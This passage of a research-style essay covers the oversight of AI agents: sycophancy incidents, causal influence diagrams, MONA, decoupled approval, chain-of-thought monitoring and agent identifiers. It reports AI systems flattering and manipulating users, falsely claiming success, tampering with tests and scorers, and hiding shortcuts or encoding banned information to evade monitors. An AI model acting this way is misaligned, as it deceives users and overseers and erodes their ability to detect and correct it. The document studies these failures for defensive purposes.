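In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that OpenAI had tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. One version did best partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

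Choosing a model version by how often users return has much the same effect as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. The company keeps the version that produces the most return visits, even if return visits play no part in each version's training. Overseers therefore need to check the measures a company uses to choose between models as well as the reward it uses in training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought that recent versions before the update were also too sycophantic, so restoring the previous version solved only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cover a much longer period than the few days of the April update, and we can't tell from them how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. There is also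 no evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people the way Williams and colleagues' models did. It may have flattered everyone, with much worse consequences for a few people.

### What overseers could measure

Looking at results for different groups of users, instead of one average, can help reveal problems that affect only a small share of them. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, 0.1% of users was 500,000 people. But splitting up the ratings would not be enough, because people whom a model has swayed may be its most satisfied users.

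*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe cases, those with severe potential to distort beliefs, made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Overseers therefore need to check some outcome other than the rating, such as whether the ticket exists or whether the user later regrets following the advice.

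Testers can also ask a model the same question on behalf of different invented users and compare the answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way and found that they agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a user's profile came just before the question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of context from 38 real users and found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement. A test that omits such context could make a model look more independent than it is in use. Invented profiles don't expose anyone's private data, but they reveal only the kinds of targeting that testers think to look for.

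**Comparison with people who did not use the agent.** A company's usual trial compares a new version with the current one, so it will miss any influence that both versions share. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, included a comparison group that read information cards instead of talking to the model, Gemini 3 Pro. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures the effect of conversation beyond that of one-sided reading.

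The model generally changed people's views on public policy and investment more than the cards did. One version of the model was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held about health supplements. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't safely assume that results from one country apply elsewhere.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people who had used a sycophantic AI were less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour, and more likely to say they would use the AI again. A company that counted only return visits would have recorded the sycophancy as an improvement.

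**Delayed ratings.** A user who believes a false booking confirmation may give a thumbs-up today, but not after finding on the day of the flight that there is no booking. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulation of what happens next before they judge an answer, and argues mathematically that this generally reduces the mismatch between ratings and real benefit. In Sharma and colleagues' data, ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. But ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and most of those users expressed no regret. Delaying the rating would not help if the user never discovers the mistake.

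Delayed ratings are also risky to use as a reward. Krueger and colleagues' learners began to exploit their influence on later rounds when the outer loop took longer-term results into account. Similarly, an agent rewarded for how someone feels in a month would have a reason to influence that person for the whole month. It may be safer to use delayed ratings to check the agent but not to train it.

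An outside rater who reads the conversation afterwards has not been flattered by the agent. Williams and colleagues point out that an agent usually has no information about a paid rater, so it cannot exploit that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. The rater would also need the record of what the booking tool did, since the conversation alone may look like excellent service.

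The choice of raters matters as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and found that raters only modestly favoured agreeable answers overall. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The two collections differed much more when a user had made an invalid claim about morality or personal relationships. Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in these cases, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The collections contain different questions and answers, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

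### Persuasion, manipulation and privacy

None of these measurements can show whether the influence was wrong. A model that persuades a smoker to quit has changed that person's behaviour, and the smoker may well be grateful and rate it highly. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, while rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that the person can examine. But their measure of changed minds includes both kinds of influence.

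The researchers also counted manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. In the policy conversations, these techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they swayed. A monitor that counts suspicious phrases could therefore misjudge how much a model influences people, while one that measures only influence could penalize a model for making a good argument.

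One approach is to remove the agent's control incentive, its built-in reason to influence users to gain reward, and leave people free to change their minds. Krueger and colleagues prefer this to rewarding an agent for keeping users' preferences fixed, which would give it a reason to resist even changes that come from good evidence.

Better measurement also requires companies to know more about users. A company would have to know which users have a history of delusions to compare their outcomes with those of other users. It would have to follow people across conversations, and perhaps track their finances or medical care, to learn whether advice harmed them. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could detect regret only if users expressed it before the conversation ended. Replacing names with codes, as the CAT does for investors, would offer less protection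 here because people often identify themselves in what they write. A company could follow volunteers instead, but the people most at risk may be among the least likely to sign up.

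## Causal diagrams that list an agent's routes to reward

Checking whether users later regret an agent's advice takes substantial resources and covers only one channel. An overseer needs a list of channels before choosing between them. A causal influence diagram is one way to make that list.

The diagram has a square for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward, and a circle for anything else that can vary, such as a file or a user's mood. An arrow means that one thing can influence another, except that arrows into the square show what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. The method assumes that the agent wants the highest expected reward.

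### From arrows to incentives

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a rule for diagrams with one decision, though that decision can represent a whole strategy. Such a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through that variable to the reward.

A recommender that earns reward for clicks shows posts that can change a user's opinions. Those opinions affect what the user clicks on, so under the rule the recommender may have an incentive to change them. The opinions the user held before seeing the posts also affect clicks, but the recommender cannot change those, so it has no control incentive on them.

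A causal diagram can rule out a control incentive but can't prove that one exists, as Everitt and colleagues say in their work on reward tampering. If no path from the agent's action to its reward runs through a variable, the agent has no incentive to control that variable, whatever the numbers are, because either the agent can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the reward. If there is such a path, some set of numbers that fits the arrows would create an incentive, but the real numbers may not, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

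Agents also don't always act on the incentives they have. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could do so through someone else's more privileged account. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions of each task, so some of the 86 runs may not have broken any rule. Blocking the official procedure raised the shortcut rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

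A diagram cannot predict differences like these, because it doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Overseers can use it to list the channels, but they need experiments to rank them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent's action is the square and its score is the diamond. The circles are the answer it hands in, a shared store of files, the other agents, and the scorer, meaning the scoring program in whatever state it is in when it runs. The arrows are:

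- The action can change the answer, the store and the scorer.
- The store can influence the other agents, who read it, and the scorer, which loads software from it.
- The other agents can change the answer and the scorer.
- The answer and the scorer determine the score.

The company logs the answer and every upload to the store, but not what the other agents do or whether the scorer has changed.

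| Path | Example | Intended? | What the logs cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action → answer → score | The agent fixes the bug | Yes | Answer |
| Action → scorer → score | It edits the scoring program | No | Nothing |
| Action → store → scorer → score | It uploads an altered package that the scorer loads | No | Store |
| Action → store → other agents → answer → score | It leaves a request, and another agent writes the fix | No | Store and answer |
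| Action → store → other agents → scorer → score | It leaves a request, and an agent with more access edits the scorer | No | Store |

All four circles lie on at least one path, so the rule allows a control incentive on each of them. A monitor that reads only the answer misses three of the five paths entirely. On the path where another agent writes the fix, it sees a good answer but no sign of who wrote it. If the monitor also reads the store's log, the only path it still misses entirely is the direct edit to the scorer.

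### Watching the nodes next to the score

Only the answer and the scorer have arrows into the score, so every path must pass through one of them. Watching both covers all five paths, including the direct edit. It also covers upstream routes that nobody listed. For example, the agent might post a web page that persuades another agent to edit the scorer. That route passes through the scorer even though the web page isn't in the diagram. This claim about coverage is an inference from the shape of the diagram, not a result that Everitt and colleagues prove in *Agent Incentives*.

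The company can check the scorer by rescoring the same answer with a clean copy kept elsewhere. Checking the answer is harder, because one written by another agent may look like honest work. The company would have to start with surprisingly good answers and trace how they were produced, as SEBI did with Jane Street's profits, so it would still need the store's log.

This approach fails if the diagram is missing an arrow into the score. For example, if the score depends on how fast a program runs, the diagram needs a circle for the load on a shared processor, with an arrow to the score. But the company designed the score, so it should find it easier to list everything the score depends on than everything the agent can affect.

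Watching the score also misses harm that never changes it, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an early paper on these diagrams, separates incentives to control something from incentives to get information through it. The agents' incentive for the break-in was mostly to get information, since they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. A diagram would need at least two decisions to show this incentive, with a path from the break-in to what the agents knew, to their next attempt, and then to the score.

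If the scorer is a person, there is no untampered copy to compare with. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that a rater must observe an agent's behaviour before judging it, so there is always a path to reward through the rater. Giving the rater an AI adviser may make deception harder, but the path remains, and the agent has a reason to deceive the adviser too.

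### Taking a path out of the reward

A designer can also change the reward so that a path no longer leads to it. In the recommender example, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes. The agent then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for choosing posts the user already likes. If the model learns from clicks by people whom earlier posts have influenced, the path returns.

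*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this idea. The designer picks a variable that the agent should not use as a means to an end, then calculates the reward as if that variable had taken the value it would have had under some default action. The agent can still change the variable, but gains no reward by doing so.

In one toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective is rewarded as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long route and earns 1. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. Similarly, an agent trained this way might not break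 a scorer but could still exploit one that was already broken.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt mention a market price as a variable that an agent may have no legal right to influence deliberately. The simulated trader that learned to move a benchmark would have had no reason to do so if its outside position had paid out at the price the benchmark would have reached without its trades. But someone would have to estimate that price, which is also a problem in the Jane Street case. The researchers acknowledge that experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a good simulator or further assumptions.

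They also tried the method on the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' experiment. Readers' interests still changed, but more slowly, and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. In that simulation people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations had some effect. Removing an agent's reason to cause a change does not prevent it from causing the change by accident.

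### Asking about a different action

Another remedy deals with agents that tamper with their own feedback. In Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the agent chooses two actions independently, using the same strategy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and it learns only from that rating:

rating received = approval of the action asked about + distortion caused by the action taken

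Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes separately from the action it asks about, and tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action, so honest work averages 6 and tampering averages 5. Because honest work still rates one point higher, the agent learns to prefer it.

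The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
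| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental. Most of the improvement came from using approval, which the agents maximised one step at a time. Asking about a separate action removed most of what was left.

Training an agent against a monitor can teach the agent to evade it. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

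The mathematical guarantee holds only if any tampering distorts every rating equally. An agent that persuades a rater to favour one action breaks this condition. The rater must also be able to judge an action's long-term value. In the experiment, the ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards, and human raters may do worse.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language-model agents that work in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step and collect the reward in a later one. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. Leaving a note in a shared store, for example, would earn reward only if the overseer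 judged the note a good idea at the time.

In a diagram of one step, later events no longer lie on any path to that step's reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control those events. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a bad step look sensible.

They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

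A model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests it had not written.

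A model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

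An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined released results in which ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time and training with MONA never did.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers.

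In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems could do only limited harm. The break-in at Hugging Face eighteen months later weakens that argument, although MONA still reduces performance.

The approval must also not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the agent went back to signalling nationality. Approval based on prediction avoids this but is hard to get right. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat, and Heath's training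 runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals.

### Who draws the diagram

All of this depends on someone knowing which nodes and arrows belong in the diagram. A diagram of OpenAI's tests from April 2026 might well have left out the package repository, or shown it only as a source of software, with no arrows from one agent to another. Everitt and colleagues also concede that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams. In OpenAI's tests, the agents had a new message board within days after the company rebuilt the repository.

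Adding every conceivable arrow would not solve the problem either. An agent with internet access can influence so many things that nearly everything would lie on some path, so the diagram would no longer help anyone choose what to watch.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents draw the diagrams themselves in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*. The agent reads its task and the actions available to it, adds nodes and arrows one at a time, consults the diagram before acting, and can revise it as it learns more. On a benchmark of 4,050 risky coding requests, GPT-4o refused 46.9% with this method, compared with 30.8% when a prompt simply told it to be careful. On harmless phone tasks, the method lowered the success of two models by up to 14%, mainly because the models asked permission before reading text messages.

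The software that checks these diagrams looks for structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts, so it would accept a structurally sound diagram that left out the shared store. The diagrams are meant to make the agent consider the consequences of its actions, not to guide monitoring. An overseer who used them to choose what to monitor would be relying on the agent to disclose its own routes to reward.

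Ward and colleagues list inferring accurate enough causal models as an open problem, but an overseer can test for arrows close to the score with a simple experiment. Farquhar and colleagues showed that nationality affected the loan decisions by changing only the nationality on an application. A company could likewise alter the shared store, submit the same answer again, and see whether the score changes. This can reveal an arrow missing from the diagram, but only if someone thinks to test the store.

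## Reading an agent's reasoning instead of watching every channel

Testing a shared store for a missing arrow works only if someone already suspects the store. An agent that uses the store may mention it in its written reasoning, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board while no monitor was reading. An overseer could therefore read what agents write about their plans instead of trying to log everything they might use.

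We have fairly good reason to expect plans to appear in writing, because developers train reasoning models to work through problems in text before they act. The training favours whatever text leads to a high reward, and since the models learned language from people, the most useful text is usually ordinary language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the condition for relying on this. Whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in a form the monitor can read. The text doesn't have to fully explain how the model reached its decision. The condition does not cover harmful actions too simple to need any reasoning.

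### With and without the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps detect misbehavior. OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time on coding tasks, in which the agent had to add a feature to a program so that automated tests passed. The agent found that, in nearly every task, it could pass without doing the work by either ending the test run early or making the tests skip themselves.

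The researchers asked GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. One version of this monitor read the agent's reasoning, actions and outputs, and the other read only the actions and outputs.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats combined | Alerts that matched one of the two cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
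| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor missed 40 of every 100 cheats without the agent's reasoning and 5 with it. The last column understates the accuracy of both versions, because GPT-4o was checking for any misbehaviour and some of the unmatched alerts were probably other kinds of cheating.

A simple text search could find both of these cheats once somebody knew what to search for, so they were not a hard test. The monitor was more useful for cheats that nobody had listed. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. It also flagged agents that got around OpenAI's block on editing the tests by altering software libraries the tests depended on, and agents that recovered the intended solution from files OpenAI had failed to remove. A log of changes to the test files would have shown neither of these last two cheats. Baker and colleagues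 found few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they had not searched systematically.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, made a broader comparison in December 2025. It scored each monitor by multiplying the share of runs with the target behaviour that the monitor flagged by the share of runs without it that the monitor cleared. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only actions and outputs, and monitors that read everything generally did best.

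Some of these monitors raised a fair number of false alarms in the tests. Guan and colleagues say false alarms have not been a big obstacle when similar monitors read the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents, but they give no figures.

### When the reasoning leaves something out

In one group of Guan and colleagues' tests, the agent's tools failed or the task lacked necessary information. Some agents claimed to have finished anyway, and their reasoning contained no sign that they were going to lie. A false claim like this takes almost no planning. The booking agents that Williams and colleagues trained to report false successes might be equally hard to catch by reading their reasoning, but a record of what the booking tool did would immediately show that their reports were false.

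Reading a model's reasoning also works poorly for detecting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports very low monitorability scores on a task in which models judged personal disputes and tended to side with the user. Reading the reasoning therefore helps least in detecting some kinds of influence on people that ordinary logs also miss.

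Models' written reasoning also omits some influences on their answers. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), models were given questions with a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it acknowledged doing so only about 25% of the time. This is worrying, but copying a hinted answer takes one easy step. An agent that needs to find a password, move files and coordinate with other agents has more to work out, and is likely to write more of it down.

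Even complete reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic's monitors, for example, believed an agent that mistook its surroundings for a simulation. They needed evidence about the network, which the agent's reasoning could not provide.

Guan and colleagues found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. To give monitors more reasoning to read, a company could therefore replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, though this would use more computing power and perform slightly worse. Asking the agent afterwards whether it had done anything questionable also helped, but less so when the monitor could read only the reply and not the reasoning behind it. This may partly explain why AISI learned so little by asking models whether they had cheated.

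### Training that changes the reasoning

If a monitor can recognise cheating, a developer might be tempted to use its verdicts in training. Baker and colleagues tried this with less advanced agents on similar coding tasks. The agents were able to edit the tests, though their instructions forbade it, and a run counted as cheating if the program passed the edited tests but failed the originals. One agent earned reward for passing the tests, while the other also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor, which in this experiment read only the agent's reasoning.

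At first the second agent wrote more correct programs than the first and cheated no more. Later it also learned to cheat. It still cheated less overall than the first agent, but the monitor caught almost none of it. Its reasoning described sensible ideas for fixing the program, but then it edited a test. An overseer who saw only the monitor's reports would have concluded that the training had worked.

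The near-zero detection rate applies to a monitor that could not see the agent's actions. Baker and colleagues think a monitor that also saw the actions would have caught cheating this simple. More complicated cheating would be harder to carry out without writing about it, but they expect more capable models to need less written reasoning.

They also tried using the monitor only as a filter, drawing up to 32 attempts from each agent and accepting the first that raised no alert. Midway through training, all 32 attempts often raised alerts for the agent that had never trained against the monitor. That is inconvenient, but the developer at least learns that something is wrong.

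*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The first figure alone suggests that the problem had shrunk by more than half. But Google's safety report, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If those signs are a reasonable guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start:

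| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, the shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The 61% refers to how often words related to cheating appeared, so the model may also have used fewer of those words each time it mentioned a shortcut.

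In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, such mentions stayed about constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the figures do not estimate how often Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) states the general lesson in its title. An overseer needs a count of misbehaviour that does not come from the reasoning, such as one based on Google's check of the solutions.

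Other developers have made similar mistakes with models they released. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that scorers could read the reasoning during part of several models' training, including that of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic had exposed reasoning to the reward process in about 8% of training episodes for three models, and Redwood Research counts three incidents at the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

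Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's evidence before publication, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and mostly agreed with its conclusion. The reviewer still worried about rare behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scorer handled 1.5% of training runs. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and got a lower score each time, that would affect only 15 runs in every million. But training is so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and OpenAI's general tests would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at about 3%.

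Hiding the reasoning from scorers may not be enough to protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, examined whether penalties on a model's final answer also affect the reasoning before it, for example by penalising a word in the answer and counting how often it appears in the reasoning. Models may also inherit habits from earlier models whose outputs they train on. And if developers fix only the faulty tasks that a reasoning monitor flags, the remaining faults are the ones agents exploit without mentioning them in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues note this last risk in OpenAI's own practice, though they had found no evidence that it had caused damage.

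Training on a flawed reward can also make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found this when it compared pairs of models trained from the same starting point, one on a reward that it could earn by cheating and one on the true reward. The finding is a problem for monitoring because flawed rewards are a main reason for wanting a monitor.

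In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers rewarded models for reasoning that made their outputs easier to predict than they were from the task alone. This substantially restored monitorability in models where they had deliberately damaged it, including some trained against a monitor. The method is promising, but a developer who used it would again be training the reasoning directly, and would need independent evidence that the model had become more open about its actual plans.

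### Recorded chats on the trading floor

Financial regulators have long used written evidence of intent. Libor was a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' daily estimates of their own borrowing costs. Traders who held swaps tied to Libor asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them. The submission was the trigger, the averaging formula was the link and the swaps were the target. An estimate a hundredth of a percentage point too low looks much like an honest one, so investigators relied heavily on recorded chats and emails in which traders asked for the rate they wanted. Barclays paid about $450 million to US and British authorities in 2012, and other banks paid more later.

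Even explicit requests did not settle every case. In 2022, a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the submissions were false. The messages showed what the traders wanted, but prosecutors also needed evidence of what the bank could honestly have submitted. A reasoning monitor's alert has the same limitation, because an agent may write that it plans to cheat and then fail, or do honest work instead.

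US rules require brokers and many other financial firms to keep business messages, but staff at many of them used WhatsApp, personal text messages and other apps that their employers did not record. In December 2021, JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million for failing to keep such messages. By early 2025, the SEC and the CFTC had imposed more than $3 billion in penalties on over 100 firms. The last large batch of SEC settlements came in January 2025, just before the agency's leadership changed. In 2026 firms still had to keep the messages, but the SEC was no longer pursuing mass settlements.

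The penalties were mostly for failing to keep records, so they don't show that staff were hiding manipulation. Many people probably used these apps because their clients did. But whatever the motive, an investigator who searches the official chats finds nothing, and nobody can tell what the missing messages contained. A drop in suspicious chats would be as ambiguous as Google's 61%.

Traders can plan a scheme in their heads or discuss it over a drink, but a current AI agent often needs to write down its reasoning to succeed at hard tasks. A bank that reads evidence of manipulation can hardly leave the trader unpunished, so its staff learn to be careful about what they write. An AI developer can instead stop the run, discard the result and fix the task without using the monitor's verdict in training.

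It is uncertain how long this advantage will last. OpenAI found that monitorability did not fall materially during two of its largest training runs, but warned that much larger runs might have a different effect. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when instructed to, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

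### Why supporters still want the other records

OpenAI, which has published much of the evidence in favour of reasoning monitors, lists them as one layer of protection alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated review of agents' code. It also sees them as a complement to methods that examine a model's internal calculations, because each has its own blind spots.

The experiments support that position. When Baker and colleagues' agent stopped writing about its cheating, the edited tests were still in its files, and comparing them with the originals would have revealed the edits. Reading the reasoning is most useful for finding channels nobody thought to log and for explaining actions that look routine. In the earlier example of an agent that slows a shared machine during a timed test, the command log shows an ordinary calculation, but the reasoning might reveal why the agent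 started it at that moment. Someone would still need the machine's load records to confirm that the calculation changed the score.

Reading the reasoning also requires access to it. Guan and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models out of their comparison because those companies gave outside users only summaries of the reasoning. A business that runs an agent built on such a model may have to rely on the developer's monitor. An organisation whose systems the agent enters usually can't see any reasoning and has only its own logs.

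## Agent identities, joined logs and reports between organisations

Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs who was running the agents that broke in. Several research groups and standards bodies want to give agents identifiers, similar to car number plates, that any observer can record and that a registry links to someone responsible.

### What an identifier would record

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one session with one user. The model's name isn't enough, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and an attacker may have hijacked only one of them. The record behind the identifier could include:

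| Part of the record | What an investigator could learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which known faults to look for | The documentation may describe an older version |
| Operator (the company running the agent) | Whom to ask to stop it | People can run agents on their own computers |
| User | Who gave the instructions | It is private, so few people should see it |
| Parent agent | Which agent created this one | A user can copy one session's text into a new session, which breaks the link |

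Recording each agent's parent is especially useful when an agent splits up its work. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies to make the calls. The telephone company stores each caller's identifier, and the police follow the parent links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace the calls through internet addresses, so identifiers might only save time here.

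Services can already cancel the access key of an agent that misbehaves. But a key usually works for only one service, so the agent can carry on elsewhere, and nobody can use the key to connect the agent's activity on two services.

An identifier also has to be hard to fake. An attacker might invent one, alter one in transit, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two, while the third requires a secure link between each identifier and what its agent sends.

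Identifying an agent doesn't require naming its user. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed, such as for a legal claim. They also want outside parties to certify facts about agents, such as which tools they can use, but warn that certificates can mislead. One study they cite found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

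### What exists in late 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that seven published stable details that a website could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common way to sign requests. In the draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, September 2026), an agent signs each web request with a private key and gives the address of its public key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request comes from the same party as before. It does not show who operates the agent or whether the request is authorised, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major intend the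 system for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

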